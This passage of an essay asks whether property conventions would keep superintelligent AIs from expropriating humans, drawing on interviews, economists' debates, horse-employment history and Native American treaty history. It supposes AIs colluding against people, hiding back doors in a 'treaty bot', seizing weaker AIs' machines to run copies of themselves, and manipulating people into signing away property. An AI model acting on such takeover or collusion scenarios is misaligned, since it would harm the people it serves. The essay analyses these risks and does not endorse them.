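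The reply assumes that AIs keep improving and that older ones can't keep up. Filan found continued progress plausible but thought AIs might eventually get about as good as physics allows. Older AIs might also stay useful by upgrading themselves. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves as well. Filan answered that designers can build an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains did not evolve to be.

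Even AIs that feel sure of their own future might hold back from robbing people if they depend on other AIs that feel less secure. In one example from the interview, the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do the other 40%. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. But the best AIs could respond by seizing the weaker AIs' computers and running copies of themselves on them, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their computers first. Whether that would work depends on how well the best AIs could protect the machines, which neither speaker claimed to know.

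### Giving AIs something to lose

The last row of the table describes an AI that has no property. It loses nothing if the system collapses, so the fear of being expropriated next won't deter it. Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages and own property. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would then have to weigh the paperclips it could buy against the risks of a revolt. *Against Coercion* proposes making an AI's ownership of its weights and computing power as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity.

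Assadi expects these rights to make developers try harder at alignment. If an AI can keep its wages, a company can recover its training costs only by building an AI that wants to repay them. Filan asked why a company would take that risk, and pointed out that a developer who can train an AI to hand over its income could probably also train it to treat people well, which would make the property rights much less important. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to align, but their successors' values could drift over many generations, and people will want a working system of property if that happens. As a compromise, the law could give developers a share of each AI's earnings.

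Under this proposal, AIs would end up owning most of the world's wealth. Assadi expects this to happen anyway, because AIs will earn more than people and invest their earnings. They could then outbid people without stealing anything. Hanson suggests in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings could still support many descendants if property stays secure, but this argument is more about people's comfort than their power.

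Assadi, the proposal's main advocate, told Filan that the risk of extinction or human slavery would be perhaps 5 to 10% with AI property rights and about twice that without them. These are guesses, but they show that even Assadi does not think the proposal would make people safe.

### What the argument needs

The convention protects people only if no AI can defeat all the others combined. In January 2026, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which an AI could become that powerful through rapid improvements to its own software. Such an explosion requires the efficiency of AI software to more than double each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that recent progress has met this condition, but expects lower returns to research during an explosion, because AIs would be limited to existing chips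 and would have to produce their own data.

This argument also requires that the strong find it hard to act together. Assadi expects hidden information and the commitment problem to trouble AIs as well as people, though perhaps less. For instance, AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. *If Anyone Builds It* expects AIs to have much less trouble cooperating, because they may be able to inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

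The most important disagreement is probably over whether AIs could prove their intentions to one another. If AIs robbed people, each AI would have reason to fear being robbed next, because it would have to guess what the others would do. If they could prove their intentions, they could rob people and prove that they would stop there. Assadi doubts that they could, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

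Slow change helps because AIs would then join an economy whose rules already cover people. Assadi compares Amazon with someone selling ice cream on a beach. The vendor couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or software but is safe from Amazon because both operate under the same law. By contrast, the British colonization of Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of where taking everything served the takers' interests. The two societies met suddenly, with an enormous technological gap and no shared legal system.

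Finally, there should be no obvious line between people and AIs. If 49 states robbed Alaska, each could imagine being robbed next. But if AIs robbed all humans, there might be no equally obvious next target, so the AIs could treat the seizure as a special case. A clear line also makes a seizure easier to organize, because AIs hardly need to conspire when each expects the others to take the AIs' side.

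In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson therefore recommends that people and machines live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions settle disputes within each group and between them. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would itself divide humans from AIs, and that slave revolts have led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. This is a problem for anyone who also wants to control AIs, because the special duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI rights may be necessary, but they mark out AIs as a separate class with a shared grievance.

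### A property system without people

In *on owning galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen rejects the idea that people's shares and land titles will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only while someone with power enforces them. He thinks AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, because people would not be parties to the AIs' agreement. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument.

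Lermen imagines AIs writing a new agreement, whereas Assadi imagines them inheriting one that already includes humans. The difference matters because humans would stay in an inherited agreement by default. Excluding them would mean changing it, and each AI would have to wonder what else might change.

An inherited rule can still become too strange to last. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board of options. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but it is safe to predict that they would end up in charge. But people are much better than mice at owning things, because they can make contracts, sue and vote. The example is most convincing where people own nearly everything, and there the AIs' fear of being expropriated next is also weakest. If people already owned only a small share,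 the AIs would have less to gain by changing the law.

AIs might also get people's property without breaking any rule. Lermen expects that an advanced AI could get people to sign everything away in a legally binding form. Human law has defenses against this, such as canceling contracts obtained by fraud and appointing guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs. AIs would have some reason to keep such defenses if the strongest could trick weaker AIs in the same way. But defenses kept to protect AIs may not cover tricks that work only on people.

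Taxes could have the same effect. Suppose a family owns land that an AI firm would rent for 100 a year. If AIs controlled the legislature and set a land tax of 30, the family could live on the remaining 70. If they set it at 95, the family would have only 5. AI landowners would pay the same tax, but they would also have income from their work, so the tax would ruin only those who lived on rent. The AIs could also spend the revenue on things that only they use.

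A tax that applies to everyone may be a greater danger than open seizure, because it doesn't single out a victim. AIs that lived mainly on rent would oppose it, and others might worry about which tax would come next. Still, many existing taxes fall mostly on one group without causing a panic about property. A reader of Patel's essay argued that AIs that resented supporting people could change the system legally, without becoming outlaws. The reader couldn't think of a clear case in which a group lost all its economic power but kept its political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example of a group that lost both.

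A reply to Lermen's post suggests that ownership could survive anyway if companies succeed in making AIs that follow published rules, including a rule to obey the law. Existing wealth might then carry over because nobody has time to replace the system. That is possible, but property would then depend on the AIs being aligned, and the convention is supposed to protect it even if they aren't.

### How far people resemble retirees

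Retirees have more protecting them than the fear of a general collapse of property rights. There are many of them, and they vote. Many younger voters have retired parents, and nearly all expect to grow old themselves. Most people would also feel that robbing the old was wrong. It is therefore hard to tell how much of retirees' safety comes from the convention.

Hanson acknowledges part of this. He lists social ties as a separate reason for restraint and concedes that ems don't expect to become human, though retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. AIs that were not copies of human brains might have no such ties. People could keep their votes only if AIs continued to respect elections they had the power to ignore.

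Caplan, also an economist, has a different objection, that the convention would have to survive for a very long time as machines experience it. Ems would live through millennia in a single human year. Caplan calculates that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, the chance per human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. After two years, the chance would be 64%.

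In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the book offers people "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling them not to worry. He added that the book makes few claims about what happens after the em era, which would last a year or two. Caplan answered that the calculation still held.

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.5%, which Caplan doesn't derive from anything. If the chance were 0.01% per generation, people would face a risk of about 1% a year. Caplan also assumes the risk stays constant, but a rule that has held for a hundred generations may be easier to trust than a new one. Still, Caplan is right that an arrangement that looks stable by human standards could be fragile if everything happens a thousand times faster. Filan raised a similar worry about the number of AIs. If each of many AIs has a small chance of seizing something, one of them eventually will, and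 others may follow because there is less left to protect. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another.

### Minorities who lost their property

Human history provides a test of part of this argument, because societies have robbed minorities while everyone else's property stayed secure. If people had feared strongly enough that they would be next, the majority would have refused to go along, or confidence in property would have collapsed.

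About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933. They made up less than 1% of the population and owned about 100,000 businesses. By 1938, boycotts, threats and new laws had closed about two thirds of these businesses or forced their owners to sell to non-Jews, often for only 20 or 30% of their value. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government demanded a billion reichsmarks from Jews, and it later took most of what they had left.

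Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his congregation. Niemöller concluded that people protect themselves by defending the rights of others. But most German property owners did not act on that reasoning, and most kept their property through the 1930s while the economy grew. The economists Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger found that large companies did worse for years after losing their Jewish managers, and estimated that this reduced the stock market's value by about 1.8% of national income. This large loss came from expelling capable people, so robbing people who did no work would not cause it.

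In 1942, the United States government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, or roughly one in a thousand of the country's residents. Most were citizens. Many had only days to sell their homes, farms and shops, and buyers took advantage. Congress later set up a claims program that paid about $37 million. A federal commission estimated in 1983 that the uncompensated losses of property and income were between $810 million and $2 billion in that year's dollars. In 1988, Congress awarded each survivor $20,000.

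Other Americans did not stop investing. The war economy boomed, although military spending could have hidden a small drop in investment. The group was so clearly defined by ancestry that few people outside it had reason to think they would be next. The survivors eventually got some compensation, which suggests that it helps to remain inside a legal system even after it has failed. But they were also voters with allies in Congress, and the money came more than 40 years late.

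These cases show that a majority can rob a minority without wrecking its own economy if the minority is small and clearly distinguished from everyone else. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, since many other small and unpopular minorities have kept their property. Hatred and wartime fear also drove both governments, and Assadi argues that most such seizures came from motives like these rather than calculation. AIs might have no such feelings about people.

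Assadi's examples of restraint include Indian royal houses that kept their lands under British rule and the Aztec royal family, which joined the Spanish nobility. As Assadi told Filan, the Spanish admitted the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. The Aztec nobles kept their position partly because they were useful to the conquerors, and people would no longer have that protection among much more capable AI agents.

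## The record of horses and other unequal partners in nature

Horses are the standard example of workers made obsolete by a machine. But for a century and a half before that, new technology mostly kept them in work. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as in a cart, but canals made transport so cheap that England still needed at least as many horses as before. Railways ended some of their work. According to the forum essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But people and goods had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

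The internal combustion engine eventually took over nearly all the work horses did, whereas canals and railways had each changed only one kind. In 1900, anyone who predicted that machines would soon replace the horse could expect to hear how often that prediction had failed.

### How American farms replaced their horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960, as the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode report in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). Numbers fell first in cities and mines. There were 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

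Tractors replaced horses on farms one task at a time. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which came out in 1924, could do both and also power the equipment it towed. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors good at hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed a horse for any task.

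The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power with animal counts from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The 1960 count is from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
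| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Horses lost their place in the industry even though demand for the pulling power they supplied was growing. Total pulling power more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960.

For a long time, horses and tractors seemed to go together. In 1940, about four fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. A 1915 tractor sales booklet had assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. But by the mid-1920s, animals already usually accounted for only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers invested in, although they still supplied most of the power in use.

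### Why cheaper horses still lost

The delay came partly from the price of horses, which fell along with demand. By 1925, a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after inflation. Prices fell even where there were hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horses had lost half their value in five years because northern farms and cities were selling theirs. Pay could likewise fall in places where few employers use AI, if people who lost their jobs elsewhere came looking for work.

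A fall in the price of horses reduces breeding before it reduces the number of horses at work. Suppose it costs $100 to raise a colt to working age and a grown horse sells for $70. Nobody who breeds horses for money will raise another, but a farmer who already has a horse will keep working it as long as a year's work is worth more than a year's upkeep. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one "Dobbin's q", after a measure economists use for investment in factories. When this ratio fell by 10% and stayed there, the number of colts relative to the herd fell by about 7 to 9%.

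The number of farm horses and mules fell mainly because old animals died and few young ones replaced them. In 1931, the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Farmers often kept animals they no longer needed, partly out of affection. According to Csorba's figures, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. By 1956 the share was about 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

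Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, because farms grew more and fewer animals ate hay. Readers of the essay on horse employment wondered why cheaper feed hadn't saved the horses. The most likely answer they found was that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time had not become cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode's figures fit that explanation. Americans spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal if mules are included. A horse needs that care whether or not it works, and by 1956 about two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

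Comparative advantage couldn't make up for this. In the essay's example, a horse can plow one acre a day or move 5 tons of freight a mile, while a tractor can plow five acres or move 50 tons a mile. The horse has the comparative advantage in plowing, and having it plow one acre frees the tractor to move 10 more tons a mile. If that extra freight earns $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off plowing with the tractor and getting rid of the horse.

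AI could reduce the cost of supporting a person more broadly than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse. It could also improve the tools people work with. In a simple model that the essay's author adds in the comments, wages hold steady if those tools improve about a third as fast as full automation does. Tools for horses seem to have improved very little between 1910 and 1960, and cities made horses' surroundings worse by rebuilding the roads for cars.

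### Leontief and his successors

Economists associate the comparison between horses and human workers with Wassily Leontief. One essay dates his use of it to 1966, though someone else may have thought of it earlier. He was certainly using it by 1979, when he argued in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the market would no longer shorten working hours by itself as machines replaced labor. But he thought people could still choose shorter hours, because "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote.

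Leontief developed the point in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He argued that cutting a horse's oats could postpone its replacement by a tractor, just as cutting wages could postpone a worker's replacement. But tractors could keep improving, while the oats could be cut only so far. He thought wages could be cut even less. He proposed shorter hours combined with income from outside the labor market, such as an expanded Social Security.

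The economic historian Gregory Clark returned to the subject in 2007, describing the horse as a type of employee whose job largely vanished. England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to a passage of Clark's that Transport Geography quotes in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark's best-known remark, which appears in Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012), is that some wage would always have kept every horse employed, but that it "did not pay for their feed." The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted this in a book on automation, and later made the comparison the title of an article, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

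Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* uses horses to test a reassuring prediction from economists that most workers will still have useful tasks however far automation goes. It replaces "workers" with "horses", and the resulting prediction would have sounded reasonable a century ago.

Leontief's warning has so far been a poor forecast. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen. This is good evidence that computers up to now have been more like canals, which gave horses work, than tractors, which replaced them. The horse's history shows that such a pattern can end after a long time, but it can't show when that will happen to human workers or whether AI will cause it.

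### What people have that horses lacked

People can learn new trades, as horses couldn't, and this is a large part of why earlier machines did people so little lasting harm. But retraining helps only if some other job pays enough to live on, so it stops helping once human labor is worth little everywhere. The ability to make contracts also stops helping at that point if a person has only work to sell. A worker can agree to lower pay, which a horse never could, but Leontief's point about oats applies to workers too.

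Fast replacement further weakens people's bargaining position. A commenter on the forum post *What about the horses* suggests that engines replaced horses partly because factories could make engines faster and more cheaply than breeders could raise horses, so engines soon filled any niche where they were slightly better. A horse takes about three years to reach working age, while the commenter estimates that starting a new AI worker takes 20 minutes.

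The value of property doesn't depend on its owner's ability to work. In a passage that DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the ability to own capital a critical difference between people and horses. Each year, a farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland, besides what it grazed. If it had owned those acres, it could have kept eating after tractors replaced it.

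Horses that owned land might also have had trouble keeping it. Once the horses were gone, American farmers could use about 79 million more acres of cropland to grow food and fiber for people, which increased the effective supply by around 30%. Landowning horses would have held something very valuable just as they stopped being useful. Real horses had no claim to the land, so the example can't show whether such a claim would have held. The example also isn't reassuring for people without property. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves note that the ownership of capital has always been very uneven and has become more so.

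Votes keep their force when wages fall. Leontief imagined that if horses could have joined the Republicans or the Democrats, Congress could easily have retired 20 million unemployed horses to pasture, perhaps by declaring it necessary for national defense and charging it to the military budget. Voting would protect people only while AI agents respected election results.

The last difference Brynjolfsson and McAfee give between humans and horses is that humans can revolt, a point Brynjolfsson repeats in a set of slides (2017). Humans don't need to be useful to threaten revolt, but the threat weakens as the other side becomes harder to hurt.

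People also decide for themselves whether to have children. Horse numbers fell mostly because owners bred fewer of them, so humans wouldn't face the main cause of the horses' decline. Control over reproduction doesn't raise wages, though, and may even hold them down, because the supply of workers doesn't shrink when employers want fewer of them. The horse comparison is therefore strong evidence about pay but weak evidence about survival. For agents that own property and can negotiate, it mainly shows how much they would depend on that property.

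### Trading with ants

Horses worked for people before the tractor, but pessimists about AI sometimes make a less favorable comparison, saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks they are wrong about why. Grace (2023) lists jobs that ants could do better than people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, delivering glue to cracks and chasing other insects off crops. Ants have little worth stealing, and people couldn't get these services by robbing them.

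Grace estimates ants would be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 of sugar. Grace raises the pay to $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The cafeteria could have a clean floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

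Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. AIs and people can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails on the most important point.

This is a good argument that a vast difference in ability does not by itself rule out trade, but it is less reassuring about the terms of that trade. Ants are useful to us because they can do things we can't, and Grace accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Still, Grace expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way.

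One deal Grace imagines offering ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". Both sides do better than they would with a massacre, so the ants get more than their disagreement point. But if they have to abandon their nest, they are worse off than if they had never met a human, which is their no-interaction baseline. Another of Grace's offers, a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house, is better for them. Being able to talk makes either deal possible, but which one the ants get depends on what people would do to them otherwise.

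Critics also point to animals that people can communicate with. Dogs understand instructions and rewards, but owners seldom bargain with them. A dog that stars in films may earn its trainer a fortune and receive only treats in return. If dogs of one kind are hard to manage, people breed a different kind.

Defenders of Grace's view can reply that owners do make small trades with dogs, such as a treat for not barking at the doorbell, and would make more if they could explain what they wanted. That is fair, but a dog still can't hold out for a better deal. They can also point out that many owners spend heavily on what their pets seem to like, but that spending comes from affection rather than bargaining. Dogs show that a stronger party that can trade may still prefer to own and shape the weaker one. People would start out in a much stronger position than dogs, however, and the example doesn't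 show how a stronger party would treat a weaker one that already had property and legal representation.

### Mitochondria and other kept partners

Some partnerships between very unequal organisms have lasted for more than a billion years. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They are about as secure as a partner can be, because most cells would die without them. But as Mohseni notes, most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, so the host now controls them.

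That security depends on the partner still being needed. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, lost its mitochondria completely after it acquired another way to do their remaining work. Some other organisms that live without oxygen have kept shrunken mitochondria that no longer supply energy, because these still help make iron-sulfur clusters, which many proteins need. One small indispensable job can therefore be enough to keep a partner, at least when that partner takes up little room.

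*Monocercomonoides* replaced its mitochondria through evolution, without planning to, but AI agents that found it risky to rely on people could set out to replace them. Biology may therefore understate how quickly such a dependence could end. People, unlike mitochondria, can also plan. While AI still needed them, they could ask for shares in its output that would continue after that need ended. This raises the commitment problem again, because AI might not honor the deal.

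Organisms also have ways to deal with partners that cheat. Bacteria in soybean roots supply the plant with nitrogen in return for food. When the bacteria in one root nodule stop supplying nitrogen, the plant reduces that nodule's oxygen, and the bacteria reproduce less. Other organisms choose better partners. These methods require neither courts nor goodwill, but Mohseni points out that they work only for a partner that can withhold something the other needs. The soybean can punish its bacteria because it controls their oxygen. People who controlled AI agents' electricity could do something similar until the agents had their own supply.

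In domestication, one species gains a large influence over another's care and reproduction. This can greatly increase the weaker species' numbers, and Mohseni counts it as a mutualism. But Mohseni objects that in such a relationship with AI, people would be the domesticated partner, living on terms that AI set.

The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered. The country had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, according to a survey that Olmstead and Rhode cite, and more of them lived on farms than in 1960. People kept them for recreation, and almost none worked.

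## The record of Native American nations and their land

Native American nations owned their land, so their case differs from that of horses, which never had a claim to the land that fed them. The nations could bargain over their land, fight for it and eventually sue for it. Between 1784 and 1911 they made about 600 treaties and agreements with the United States. At the start of that period the United States was anxious to avoid fighting them, and by the end it could defeat any of them. Their record shows how a weaker party's terms changed as the gap in power widened.

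The nations had a strong bargaining position at first. In the 1790s the federal government had little money and a tiny army, and it feared that the nations would side with Britain if Britain invaded from Canada. Buying land was cheaper than fighting for it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes."

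### When each side prefers a sale

*Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), treats disputes over land as a choice between buying and fighting. Fighting wastes lives and property, so there should usually be some price that both sides prefer to a war. Their main result, as the legal scholar Kades summarizes it in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, is that the price depended on what each side expected to happen if they fought.

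Suppose settlers value a tract at 100 and the nation living there values it at 80. If nobody could take the land by force, the nation would sell for no less than 80. Now suppose the settlers have a 60% chance of winning a fight, which would cost them 30 and the nation 10. Fighting is worth 30 to the settlers, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. Fighting is worth 22 to the nation, so it would accept anything above that.

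| | Least the nation would accept | Most the settlers would pay | Price if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the land | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Settlers would do the fighting | 22 | 70 | 46 |
| An army would fight for them | 22 | 45 | 33.5 |

In the last row, taxpayers elsewhere bear most of the cost of a war and the settlers bear only 5. All three rows end in a peaceful sale, but in the last two the nation gets less than the land is worth to it.

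An army also makes war more likely. If the nation thought it had a 70% chance of winning, it would demand at least 46. Settlers would agree to that if they had to do their own fighting, but not if they had an army behind them. Soldiers may also want war for their own reasons. Anderson and McChesney, quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, argue that a standing army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare."

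The example simplifies by having the settlers pay for the land. The federal government usually made the purchase, so taxpayers paid whether the government bought the land or sent an army to seize it. The settlers' main reason to prefer a purchase had been the danger to themselves, and an army reduced that danger.

### Treaties and battles by decade

Anderson and McChesney tested the argument by counting treaties and battles. According to a *New York Times* column by John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, then rose sharply after the Civil War while treaties stopped.

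The pattern is real, but the standing army is only one possible cause, and the dates fit poorly. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute's article dates it to the end of the Civil War. The United States had used soldiers against Native nations long before either date. Windisch (2018) argues that a disastrous defeat in the Northwest Indian War of the 1790s persuaded American politicians that they needed a standing army, which would mean that causation ran in both directions. The fighting was at its worst after the Civil War, yet the Army's strength fell for a decade from 1867, according to a military history on ibiblio.

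The treaty and battle counts also need careful interpretation. Treaties dropped to zero partly because Congress abolished them in 1871, although the government went on acquiring land through agreements, executive orders and statutes. There was also less land left to buy. The historian Lee (2017) calculated in *Accounting for Conquest* that, in the territory of the Louisiana Purchase, Native nations had by then ceded nearly 77% of all the land they would ever cede. Battle totals vary by source. A 1932 atlas lists 160 major battles, whereas Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the Army's battles and skirmishes at more than 1,500.

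Growing scarcity probably explains part of the violence. *Don't Circle the Wagons*, a 2007 book review in Christianity Today, reports that Native Americans killed 362 emigrants on the western trails between 1840 and 1860, while whites killed 426 Native Americans. Most of the few organized attacks on wagon trains came later, as settlers used up game and other resources and the Army attacked more often.

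Kades's more basic objection is that raid and trade are the ends of a range, and that the United States mixed the two to get land as cheaply as possible. Anderson and McChesney's tally counts a treaty signed under threat as trade. The number of treaties therefore shows how often the two sides avoided a battle, but it is weak evidence of how good the terms were.

### A single lawful buyer

The law also kept prices down. In 1773 and 1775, land companies bought large tracts north of the Ohio River directly from the nations living there. William M'Intosh later bought land in the region from the federal government, and the two sets of claims reached the Supreme Court. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall decided for M'Intosh, holding that Native nations could live on their land and use it but could sell it only to the United States. No other buyer could legally offer them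 a higher price.

The rule also gave Native nations some protection. Britain had adopted a version in 1763, and Congress did the same in 1790, partly because private deals led to fraud and to disputes over who had sold what. In 1764, chiefs from 24 nations agreed at Niagara to sell land only from nation to nation, which makes it harder for buyers to divide a community by dealing with its members separately.

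But the rule left the sellers with only one possible buyer. If two companies had each valued the tract in the earlier example at 100, bidding would have pushed the price close to 100 however badly the nation negotiated. Kades considers preventing such bidding among Americans the rule's main function. Mohseni's competing AIs raise their offers for human help just as rival land companies would have. If the AIs agreed that only one of them could buy from people, they would end that competition without taking anything from anyone.

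The sellers often could not act together as the buyers did. William Henry Harrison, who negotiated many treaties in the early 1800s, often invited only some of the nations that used a tract, according to *Indian Land Cessions*. He bought from those most in need of money, then used their agreement to pressure the others. He also threatened to withhold payments the government owed under earlier treaties.

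In 1795, after losing a war, the Wyandots, Delawares and others ceded 11.8 million acres for $210,000, or less than 2 cents an acre. These figures come from an official table that the commissioner of Indian affairs, T. Hartley Crawford, sent to the Secretary of War. The same table values the land that treaties left to the nations at $1.25 an acre, the government's minimum price for land it sold to settlers. Surveying and selling land took money and time, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

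Lee calculated what the United States paid Native nations for land in the Louisiana Purchase. The $15 million paid to France in 1803 had mostly bought an exclusive right to acquire that land from its owners. Between 1804 and 1970 the United States took 222 cessions there, covering 576 million acres, with some land counted more than once. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) describes cessions ranging from a Quapaw tract the size of North Carolina to a Santee Sioux parcel smaller than Central Park. The original payments averaged 31.3 cents an acre, but the median was 3.4 cents.

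Lee also found that an $800 million figure for the whole country began as a guess. Felix Cohen, a government lawyer, offered it in the 1940s while campaigning for a commission to hear the nations' claims. Many scholars repeated it, including Anderson and McChesney.

A price per acre shows how unfair a deal was only if the land's value is known, and later court cases established that value for some treaties. The Ponca ceded more than 2 million acres in 1858 for $455,500. In 1971 a claims commission awarded them another $1,878,500, the difference between that payment and the land's market value at the time of the sale. The original payment was therefore about a fifth of what the land was worth.

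### When the terms got worse

The political scientist Arthur Spirling, in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes a way to follow the terms over the whole period. He converted the roughly 600 documents into machine-readable text, had a computer measure how similar each one was to the others, and used a statistical technique to place them along a line, with similar documents close together. From the words in the documents and from treaties whose character historians already knew, he worked out that the line ran from mild terms to harsh ones, which required a nation to give up a lot of land and resources.

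U.S. treaties with Native American nations became markedly harsher in the 1820s. *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (Spirling, 2012) attributes the worsening terms to the growing economic and military power of the United States. Spirling found that it made little difference when Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871 and gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements, a change that historians had emphasized.

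By Anderson and McChesney's counts, treaties still far outnumbered battles when the terms worsened, so the nations' bargaining position weakened before they began losing wars. Anyone who judged that position by the absence of fighting would have thought it secure for another ten or twenty years.

The method measures only what the documents demanded, and the government often failed to deliver what it promised in return. Different nations also signed in different decades, so some of the change may reflect who was negotiating. *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis by Wood (1992), reached a similar conclusion from the prices, finding that the government used its military strength to pay less.

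Spirling concludes that institutional details matter little to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. That goes somewhat further than the test allows, because the 1871 reform changed who bargained for the stronger side but gave the nations no new protection. The test can't show what an independent court with the means to enforce its rulings would have done.

### What weakened the nations

The nations lost leverage when they could no longer play European empires against each other. France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, and Britain stopped being a useful ally after the War of 1812. Disease and the loss of game, which Kades calls the colonists' "natural allies," also weakened the nations' position. Disease killed a large part of the population of many nations. Settlers thinned out the game, which made hunting land less valuable to the people who lived on it and so lowered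 the price they would accept.

In practice, the number of settlers mattered most. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Between 1790 and 1871, the land in a county was more likely to pass to the United States in any decade if settlers, even a few, lived in a neighboring county. When property rights are secure, new neighbors who want land benefit its owners by pushing up the price, but for the Native American nations they were a threat. The same could be true for people who expect to live on rising rents in an economy run by AI, because the demand that raises the rent also gives others a reason to take the land.

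Federal leaders often wanted to keep their promises. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that George Washington sent troops to evict settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to the nations, but more settlers kept coming. An 1807 law let the army remove squatters, but the army seldom did. Squatters then gained enough political influence to get Congress to legalize their occupation. From 1830, a series of laws gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied.

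The commitment problem was worse because the US government couldn't control its own people. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties in which they ceded about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. California's senators objected that the reserved land might contain gold and that the whole army could not keep miners out. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. An agreement with some AI agents would have the same problem if nobody could restrain other agents, or later copies, that had not signed it.

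The terms of a treaty could change after a nation signed it, even when the Senate approved the treaty. The Dakota sold most of their land in Minnesota in 1851 for about 12 cents an acre, payable over decades, and received little of the money. The treaty they signed let them keep a strip along the Minnesota River, but the Senate then removed that provision, as Treaties Matter's *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties* describes. Later legislation restored it. In some places the government reopened the terms repeatedly, and some counties changed status through five separate treaties, orders or statutes.

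### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

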